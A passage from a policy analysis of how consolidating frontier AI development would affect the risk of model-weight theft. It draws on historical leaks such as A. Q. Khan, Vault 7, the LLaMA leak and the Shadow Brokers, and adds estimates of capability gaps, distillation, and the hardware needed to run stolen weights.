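URENCO shows what can happen after a theft. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the company in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that did research for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent more than two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, where he helped translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in 1975 after suspicions arose, and he left for Pakistan at the end of that year.

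A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 1979 that Pakistan had probably obtained essential centrifuge knowledge through Khan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan and his suppliers also sold centrifuge technology abroad, and Iran, Libya and North Korea received some. Khan admitted his role on television in 2004, almost thirty years after he left the Netherlands.

Pakistan had good reason to keep the technology to itself, but Khan, who worked inside its programme, had contacts, customers and a chance to make money. Estimates of how many new holders would follow a theft by a state should therefore allow for the possibility that an insider could resell the weights. Khan's buyers still had to obtain thousands of precisely made parts, which slowed them down and gave foreign intelligence services a trail to follow, whereas someone selling weights would have far less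 to ship.

These cases show that a single, heavily guarded programme can lose its most valuable knowledge to one well-placed person. In both, that person had legitimate access, in URENCO's case through a contractor. The contractors who gained access to an unreleased Anthropic model in April 2026 also worked for outside firms. But the two historical cases are famous because secrets got out, so they can't show how often concentrated programmes lose them. There was also no dispersed wartime bomb industry to compare with the Manhattan Project.

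### What an international project adds

A project shared between countries would depend on each member to vet the people it sends. In the Manhattan Project, the Americans relied largely on British assurances about Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. If ten countries each supplied staff, and each country's staff had an independent 2% chance per year of including someone who took the weights, the chance of an insider theft in a given year would be about 18%. A shared project would therefore still have the weakest-member problem that consolidation was supposed to remove.

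Spreading one project across several sites would cause the same difficulty. Some supporters of a worldwide project would accept a network of laboratories instead of a single facility, and Belfield considers sending the weights to licensed bodies in each member country. One project with weights in eight countries may be no easier to guard than eight separate projects, and each copy would be of the best model in the world.

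States might have less reason to steal from a project they belong to, however. One reader of Forethought's note hoped that most of the states able to steal the weights would belong to a global project and therefore not attack it. Another thought that most of the security benefits of consolidation would not apply if the United States and China merged their projects, presumably because the state most feared as a thief would already have access. A third asked whether members would put more effort into the shared project than into secret ones of their own, and imagined spies reporting everything to hidden data centres in Moscow and Washington.

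The risk of theft depends heavily on what access members get. A country that can use the model freely through the project's servers has less need of a copy, though it may still want one in case the others cut it off. If the project withholds its most capable model for safety reasons, every member has a motive to steal it, and its citizens on the project's staff have the access to do so. Belfield would exclude China to avoid this risk, but exclusion gives China a strong reason to attack from outside.

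One advantage of a shared project over a national one is that staff from rival countries could watch each other, since no member country would want another to leave with the weights. Requiring people from two countries to approve access would make it harder for one government to order a theft quietly. This would not stop a member country from taking research ideas home, because its scientists would remember them.

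### Would a government guard the weights better?

Supporters of a national project can point to classified networks, armed guards and security clearances that companies lack, but recent events make the government's record look less reassuring. According to Khaleej Times, the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI tools to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. China rejected the allegation, and Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained particularly sensitive information.

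The CIA system was unclassified and handled open-source intelligence, meaning information from websites, commercial satellites and data brokers. *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026) cites a person familiar with the incident who said no classified information was involved. Analysts who work with open-source intelligence need access to outside websites, but agencies generally keep classified systems off the internet, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). The other suspected breaches affected the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Department of Agriculture.

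Artex, the tool that officials believe the hackers used, typically tries many known software flaws that the target has not yet fixed, Hindustan Times reports. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that some intruders using it had gained privileged access in less than three hours, according to Gulf News, though the alert did not connect the tool to the breaches at US agencies. Such an attack should fail against an enclave with no outside connection, so the breaches are evidence of how well the government protects its everyday computers, but only weak evidence of how well it would protect a frontier model.

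A project would still use everyday computers for personnel files, building plans and orders to suppliers, all of which could help a spy. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records from background investigations of about 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service can use such records to find employees with debts, relatives abroad or something to hide. A national AI project would create a similar collection of records on the few people with access to its weights.

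The Department of Energy's national laboratories would be natural hosts for a government project because they already have large computers and do secret research. But an FBI agent's affidavit on a Chinese hacking campaign that ran from 2018 to 2026 lists three unnamed national laboratories among the victims, according to CBS 58's *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. The affidavit describes other organisations, including NASA and the Senate, only as targets. The break-ins may not have reached the laboratories' classified networks, so this record is worrying but incomplete.

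The closest precedent for losing weights from government custody may be the theft of the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish in 2017 under the name Vault 7. Like weights, the tools were valuable and easy to copy, and they were held by one of the world's most secretive organisations. An employee copied them from an internal network. In its own review, the CIA estimated that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, and admitted that it might never have noticed the theft if a foreign state had received the files and kept them secret.

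That theft does not show that companies would do better. The CIA's review criticised lax practices that an AI project could avoid, such as shared administrator passwords and weak controls on removable drives. A government can also do things that a company cannot, such as share classified warnings, investigate employees more deeply and prosecute people who mishandle secrets. It could offer much of this help to private firms without taking them over, as Forethought suggests.

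It is less clear whether the government has enough skilled people to help several firms at once. Khaleej Times reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian agencies and private companies, has lost staff to job cuts and gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. If people who can defend against a major intelligence service are scarce, putting them all in one project would protect its weights better than dividing them among five. But if the model were stolen anyway, fewer of them would be available to defend everyone else from the thief.

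## How far ahead of everyone else would the stolen model be?

The harm from a stolen model depends on how much it adds to what its new holder could already do. If a criminal group's downloaded model can already find flaws in hospital software, stealing a slightly better one changes little for the hospitals. If the downloaded model can't find these flaws and the stolen one can, the theft creates a new danger.

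The stolen model's absolute capability matters as well as its lead over other models. Even a large lead is no help in an attack if the model is still too weak to be useful, while a small lead can include a dangerous ability that other models lack. Nobody can say exactly what level of capability brings dangerous abilities, but several organisations have measured the gap between models.

### The gap today

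Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the time since the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better.

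The "not clearly better" standard makes this estimate generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. Requiring its actual score to be higher raises the estimated lag to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

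*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures hacking ability separately. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also placed models in simulated company networks and counted how many steps of an attack each could complete on its own. On one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

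AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the network tests less than the short tasks, because it has only a few networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar lag of six to seven months for October 2026, using a version of the index that covers only hacking.

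Using the ECI, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, close to the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports. The lag has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Some measures show hardly any gap. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, considers the difference between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". It cites ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had a rating of 1,503 and Alibaba 1,449. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. Votes are probably a poor guide to the danger from theft, though, because many models can answer an everyday question well and the most harmful tasks are much harder. When UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI /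 CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a leading Chinese model with the newest American ones on hacking tasks, it came out significantly below them. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

All these lags measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A thief's head start depends on how long the thief would otherwise have to wait for a model as good as the stolen one, which can be longer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about five months behind the American frontier, but that Chinese developers would probably match Claude Mythos Preview nine to eleven months after its announcement in April. The exact number of months is uncertain because the forecast extends straight lines through past scores, and scaling01 had to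 estimate Mythos Preview's own score.

A thief's head start can also begin before a model is announced. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, though this may not have been the version it announced. Someone who stole the weights then would have gained those six weeks too.

### Why followers stay close

80,000 Hours puts US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's, and reports an estimate that this alone should leave China about 13 months behind. The actual lag is half that, so something besides computing power must be helping Chinese companies.

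Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. Some knowledge spreads through published research, gossip and staff who change employers. Knowing that something can be done also helps, because other developers can then expect that their own attempts are likely to succeed. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories built their own within months.

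These channels also help the leaders, who read academic papers, hire from smaller laboratories and can study open-weight models. Even a follower that understood a new method the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, others can build on the finished model as well as learn from the ideas behind it. Most Chinese developers publish their best weights, so an advance by one soon reaches the rest.

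Followers can also copy abilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch describes smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that were trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. A version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) scored 94% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On a harder test, the smallest version scored 29% against R1's 80%. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a model's ability, but a small model gains less of it.

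The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese AI companies' strategy. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly used resellers that evade geographic restrictions, and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, and share information about the campaigns.

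The advisory has at least one dating error. It describes copying by DeepSeek between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This doesn't refute the general accusation. Anthropic makes the same accusation and also blames loopholes in export controls, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

It is uncertain how much distillation helps Chinese companies, even if they do it on a large scale. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as four times as many chips would. Epoch similarly guesses that distillation could reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and that followers would still need to do their own trial-and-error training for reasoning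 models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation in the strict technical sense is impossible through a commercial service, which doesn't expose the necessary information. A copier gets only the model's answers, which are useful as training material but far less useful than the weights.

### Which channels one project could close

If the estimates above are right, a consolidated project that prevented distillation by keeping its model in-house might increase China's lag from six and a half months back towards 13. Distillation would become possible again, at least partly, when the project started selling access.

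The project could also stop publishing fairly easily by keeping its research secret, but academics and foreign companies would go on publishing unless the law prevented them. Staff would be harder to control. Someone who left an American national project might have no other frontier developer to join at home but could still go abroad, and the experts RAND consulted thought that an important idea could leak in a single conversation. The project also couldn't hide that something was possible after using it in public.

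Whether developers outside the project keep releasing open-weight models depends mostly on which countries take part. An American project would have no authority over the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models. Those companies could no longer distil American models, but they would keep their researchers, their chips and each other's work. A worldwide project with an effective ban on outside training could stop new releases of frontier weights, although people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

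The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the kind of consolidation. A closed Western project competing with China might widen the gap by some months, whereas a worldwide monopoly could widen it by years. Either could also speed up its research with a model better than any outsiders had, and Epoch expects this speedup to start mattering within the next few years.

### Putting numbers on the gap

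According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. The gap Epoch measured in early 2026 was larger, averaging 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). The figures differ partly because the four-month estimate counts an open-weight model as having caught up when its score may still be lower. The stricter six-month estimate equals 7 points, which is closer to the measured gap.

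If the gap is $G_0$ when consolidation begins, the project gains $v_p$ points a year and outsiders gain $v_o$, then after $T$ years the gap is

$$G = G_0 + T\,(v_p - v_o)$$

The table applies this to three years of consolidation. The 5 points a year for outsiders is an invented figure for secret or permitted work outside the project.

| Project's pace | Outsiders' pace | Change in the gap over three years | Gap if it began at 8 points |
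|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | None | +42 | 50 |
| A third of that | None | +14 | 22 |
| 14 points a year | 5 points a year | +27 | 35 |
| A third of that | 5 points a year | −1 | 7 |

A gap of 42 points would be wider than the 32 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, which came out just over three years apart, so someone who stole the project's model would advance further in a day than the whole industry did in that time. A gap of 14 points would still be large, but institutions have recently been through a jump of roughly that size, between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

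If a closed Western project left China working outside it, the 13-month lag would equal about 15 points. A Chinese theft would then gain about as much as a theft from a slow worldwide monopoly that had improved by 4.7 points a year for two years, if outsiders had started about 6 points behind and stood still. It would gain far less than a theft from a fast monopoly.

These calculations rest on several assumptions. The trend covers only about two years of an industry in which companies compete hard and learn from each other. A single project might progress more slowly without rivals, or faster if it had all their staff and chips. The rows with no outside progress assume a ban that works everywhere from the first day. The calculations also assume that a one-point difference matters equally at every level of the index, which is doubtful. Epoch built the index to summarise test results, and nobody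 knows how many points separate a model that can help someone make a biological weapon from one that cannot.

Most supporters of consolidation want the project to be able to slow down, which would make a theft less damaging. But a slow project can also lose its lead. In the last row of the table, modest progress outside the project shrinks the gap slightly. If a ban collapsed, chips and ideas stored up during it could shrink the gap much faster. To move slowly and stay ahead, the project therefore needs strict limits on everyone else, but those limits also make its weights so valuable.

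The gap would also depend on the date of the theft. After one year at full pace, it would be 22 points, less than half of what it would be after three years. After the theft, the thief's lead over everyone else would shrink if the project kept releasing better models to the public, but it could last for years if the project paused while others were still forbidden to train.

### The time society has to prepare

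In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the period between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For instance, power grid operators could improve their security, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. AISI likewise describes the lag of open-weight models as time for cyber defenders to prepare.

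Toner thinks the buffer always ends, even without a theft, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. An ability that once needed one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a powerful home computer a couple of years later. Permanently stopping a given capability from spreading would mean watching more and more people and machines, with less and less success. She would rather delay the spread and use the time well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also urged governments to reduce the harm from a given level of AI spread, since controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

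Consolidation could lengthen the buffer by limiting the number of developers, but a theft would remove whatever was left of it, at least for the thief. If the world expected three years to prepare for an ability and someone stole the model after one year, defenders would lose two years of preparation. Today the buffer is around six months, so a theft can remove only about that much.

A secret theft would do further harm because defenders would keep planning as though they had the full three years. They might leave the slowest and most expensive work, such as replacing old control systems in water plants, until last. After a public leak, they would at least know they had to hurry.

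Some defensive work depends on getting security fixes to users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers with a more capable stolen model might do the same for more kinds of software while the people responsible for updates were still working to their old schedule.

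A long buffer also helps only if people outside the project know what is coming. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation can begin sooner, and by delaying their spread. A secretive project might have a dangerous capability for three years without any hospital or power company hearing of it. If it published detailed warnings, it would help defenders but also tell foreign intelligence services what they could gain by stealing the weights.

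Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A longer buffer therefore does little to reduce concern about critical attempts.

### Who has to wait

Keeping a model from the public does not delay everyone equally. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses a developer that must decide whether to publish a model's weights. If it withholds them, determined adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, and they obtain one after a random time. Adversaries can steal weights, distil a model or buy access through intermediaries, routes that many defenders lack. If group $i$ finds substitutes at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ per year, the chance that it has one by time $t$ is

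$$P(T_i \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

At Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year. Publishing the weights would then raise the adversaries' access by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. More generally, Commey proves that withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access over time if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

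This doesn't mean the developer should publish the weights, because opportunists who could never have stolen or distilled a model gain almost the full benefit of a release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey's simulations compare four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost none. Each policy does best under some assumptions, and how often it does so depends strongly on the range of values the simulation allows.

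Commey's model also helps to show what consolidation would change. It adds up the rates of all the routes by which a group might obtain a substitute. If, for illustration, a worldwide project cut the lawful routes to a total of 0.1 a year for each group, and adversaries had another 0.1 from theft, adversaries would wait five years on average and defenders ten. In the dispersed baseline, adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. Consolidation would slow both groups, but the gap between them would grow from about five months to five years because only adversaries can use theft.

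The project could avoid much of this by giving selected defenders early access. Commey points out that early access helps only if they finish putting their protection in place before adversaries get the model. If that work takes two years on average, a rate $\mu$ of 0.5, and the project never publishes the weights, the same assumptions give defenders a chance of finishing first of

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}$$

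where $\lambda_S$ is the adversaries' rate. In the baseline this is 34%, and under the worldwide project it is 71%. Slower spread would thus help defenders a good deal, provided that the project let them use the model. If it kept the model entirely to itself, their chance would be zero however long the buffer lasted.

Assuming constant rates simplifies the calculation but may make a consolidated project look safer than it is. If the project's lead grows every year, the reward for stealing its model grows too, and the risk of theft could be highest while defenders are still partway through the longest and most expensive work.

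## How quickly would copies spread, and who could run them?

A large capability gap is useful only to someone who has both a copy of the model and the chips to run it. The files can reach thousands of people in a day, but renting enough hardware to run a frontier model around the clock costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Many more people could therefore obtain a leaked model than could do much with it.

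### Why some thieves hoard and others publish

A state that gains a lead by stealing the weights has good reason not to share them. Anyone who received a copy might use the model against it. Sharing the weights also makes the project more likely to learn of the theft, change its defences and look for the spy. If the project never finds out, the state may be able to steal its next model too.

Criminals would rather sell stolen files, but this is hard because a buyer can't fully inspect them without receiving a copy, and the seller can later offer the same files to the buyer's rivals. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools from the NSA. It could not get the price it wanted, according to the security company mnemonic (2017), and published many of the tools the following year. A theft for profit can turn into a public leak if nobody pays enough.

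Other people publish out of principle, for attention or to hurt the owner. The French Gendarmerie nationale says the Shadow Brokers had alleged links to Russian intelligence. If the allegation is true, a state had some reason to give stolen tools away. Publishing a hacking tool embarrasses its owner and ruins the tool, because software companies fix the flaw it relies on. Publishing a model's weights wouldn't stop the project from using the model, so a state would gain less. But publication would end the project's monopoly, which might appeal to a government with too few chips to benefit much from a secret copy.

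A state could also spread some of the stolen model's abilities without sharing the stolen weights, by letting a domestic company distil the model and sell the result as its own work. If the company then published the distilled model's weights, anyone could get some of those abilities.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the link "quickly proliferated across the internet", CyberScoop reported. It was a torrent, so people who download the files also pass pieces of them on to others. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), the post contained the smallest and largest versions, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

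By 4 March, one user had the smallest version of LLaMA running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, as gHacks' *Brace for impact* shows. Meta had not trained LLaMA to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but on 13 March Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version that follows instructions, and on 30 March another academic team announced Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA. A Google researcher's memo, which SemiAnalysis later published, described "just days between major developments" after the leak.

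The leak doesn't explain all the work built on LLaMA, because academics could get the model from Meta legitimately. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. It adds that careful researchers would follow Meta's rules while malicious users ignored them.

The LLaMA leak shows how fast files spread and how fast people adapt them, but it is a poor guide to the harm a stolen frontier model could do. LLaMA was never ahead of the frontier, and eleven days after the leak OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use. LLaMA's smallest version also fitted on a single graphics card, whereas today's largest models need a whole server or more. Meta had already published the code for running LLaMA and a paper describing its design, while someone with a stolen frontier model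 might have neither.

### The Shadow Brokers leak

The NSA's hacking tools did far more damage. The most important, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over other computers on a network. According to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018), Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. Many users had not installed the fix by then.

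Within a week of the leak, security researchers found tens of thousands of computers with DoublePulsar, one of the leaked tools, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the first famous attack began.

That attack, WannaCry, started on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself, scrambled the data on each computer and demanded $300 to $600 to restore it. Fortune (2017) reported that the security company Avast counted more than 57,000 infections in 99 countries on the first day, and that some English hospitals had to turn patients away. Infections later passed 230,000. NotPetya used the same tool on 27 June, more than three months after Microsoft released its fix. The United States and Britain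 later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so governments used the leaked tool as well as petty criminals.

A publisher also can't choose the victims. Russia was among WannaCry's top targets, and *WannaCry (2017)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists the Russian interior ministry among those infected. If Russian intelligence was behind the leak, its own government was among the victims.

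A group that holds such tools in secret can behave very differently. Buckeye, a Chinese hacking group, reportedly used the exploit from March 2016, over a year before the leak, and caused no worldwide outbreak. It could choose its targets and had good reason to avoid attention.

EternalBlue needed almost no computing power, so anyone who downloaded it could use it on an ordinary laptop. A frontier model needs far more hardware, which would slow many downloaders and stop some. However, EternalBlue exploited one flaw, which Microsoft could fix. A capable model could look for new flaws, so no single update would make it useless.

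### How much hardware one copy needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a holder normally has to fit all its weights into the memory of specialised AI chips. The memory required is roughly

$$M \approx W \times b$$

where $W$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes used to store each one. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, has 1,128 gigabytes in all. The weights would fill 93% of it.

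The remaining 78 gigabytes would have to hold the model's working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of requests handled at once. LLaMA also needed more memory than its weights alone. Its seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, should take 14 gigabytes, but the user who ran it in March 2023 reported about 22.

Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters to produce each token. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters. *Mistral AI*, on systems-analysis.ru, makes this point about the company's earlier models of the same type.

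A holder can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely. One byte per parameter is already common, and NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes a version of the previous model in that format. Using half a byte halves the memory again, usually with some loss of quality. Only the leading closed developers know how large their best models are, so the table below includes a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters.

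The rental prices are based on the median for an H200 in November 2026, which was $4.61 an hour (Sarı, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*). Listings ranged from $2.09 to $13.78.

| Parameters | Bytes each | Memory for the weights | Eight-chip servers needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 2 | 2.1 terabytes | 2 | $74 |
| 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1.05 terabytes | 1 | $37 |
| 1.05 trillion | 0.5 | 0.53 terabytes | 1, about half full | $37 |
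| 5 trillion | 2 | 10 terabytes | 9 | $332 |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5 terabytes | 5 | $184 |
| 5 trillion | 0.5 | 2.5 terabytes | 3 | $111 |

Running one copy of the smaller model day and night at one byte per parameter would cost about $890 a day, or $320,000 a year. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a successful criminal group easily could. Such a group could even afford to run the 5-trillion-parameter model for a few days at a time.

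### Who has the chips

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's 5 million were roughly a quarter of the total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 20 million.

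The size of the American lead over China in AI computing power depends on whether one counts by owner or by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. These ratios, about 14 to 1 by owner and 7 to 1 by location, are both below the 16 to 1 that 80,000 Hours reports.

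Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11% when measured by electricity. This is higher than the 5%, probably partly because Chinese data centres use chips that need more power for the same work. The forecast assumes that China's share will grow to about 15% by 2031, but Epoch's work on Huawei, China's leading chip designer, gives reason to doubt this. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

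Smuggling narrows the gap somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the roughly 5% that Chinese companies own openly brings the total to about 1.6 million. Renting is harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese customers use, and that US rules don't limit it.

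Much of the world's computing power is also outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading American developers used in December 2025, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 615,000 at SpaceXAI. Together they used about 6.1 million, around a third of the world total. If a government merged all five into one project, others would still own or use about two-thirds of the world's AI chips, unless the government took those over too.

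### From one copy to thousands

The table below shows how many copies of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model different holders could run, at one byte per parameter and eight chips per copy. It treats each H100-equivalent as one H200, which has about the same computing power.

| Holder | Chips used | Running copies |
|---|---|---|
| Small group spending $1 million a year on rent | 24 | 3 |
| Company using a tenth of SpaceXAI's computing power | 61,500 | 7,700 |
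| State using a tenth of China's | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| State using all of China's | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| United States using a tenth of what its five largest owners have | 1.2 million | 150,000 |

These are upper estimates. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a copy running on H100s would need two eight-chip servers instead of one, which would halve the numbers. Some smuggled chips are older than the H100. The owners also already use most of their chips, so to run copies they would have to take chips from customers or research.

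Instead of spreading its million dollars over a year, a small group could run 100 copies for eleven days, which might be enough for one large attack. Finding the chips could be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it is to rent a cluster in 2026. In Sarı's November survey, only 30% of listings for the H100 and 10% for the newer B300 were definitely available. The typical rent for the newest chips had risen from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45. A large company or a state would already have its chips.

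The number of copies also understates how much work a holder could get done, because one copy can answer many requests at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the number of tokens a laboratory's models process each day with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes. It estimates that OpenAI had about 7 million digital workers in October 2025, counting only tasks that the models could already do. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for inference that year, so dividing the 7 million by half of its December chip total gives about eight workers per chip, or 64 per eight-chip server.

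At that rate, the small group's three copies would do the work of nearly 200 people, and the state's 20,000 copies would do the work of about 1.3 million. The comparison is crude, since a stolen model could be much larger or slower than the one OpenAI was running. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That depends on large gains in efficiency, which whoever stole the model would also need to obtain.

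Newer hardware will let holders run more copies of the same stolen model. NVIDIA claims on its developer site that its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200 when using one large Chinese model. The company has an interest in that result, but independent figures also show large gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If a state's capacity to run agents grew at the same rate, it could go from running 20,000 copies to 92,000 in a year without a second theft.

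### What the weights lack

To run the weights, a holder needs software that divides the model among several chips, sends it requests and assembles its answers. Companies routinely use free software to run open-weight models this way. That software may not support an unfamiliar design, though, and a thief who took only the weights would have to work out how the model's parts fit together.

A stolen model can also be hard to run on different chips. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, so its software may need a lot of rewriting before it works well on Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Epoch is mostly concerned with training, which is more demanding than running a model, but engineers adapting a stolen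 model would have to work with the same software.

A frontier model also works better with good tools. For a long task, it may need programs that let it search the web, run code, keep notes and recover from mistakes. The developer may have spent months adjusting these programs to suit the model. Without them, a stolen copy could do worse than the model's published test results suggest, at least at first.

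These obstacles would probably stop an amateur and delay a criminal group. They would hinder a state with its own AI laboratories much less, because its engineers already run models of a similar size. An insider who helped with the theft could also explain the design or bring the software. The estimates in the previous table are therefore more realistic for a state than for a small group, even though the state's numbers are much larger. After a public leak, a single skilled person could write the missing software and share it with everyone, much as volunteers did for LLaMA.

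### How much chip tracking could limit use

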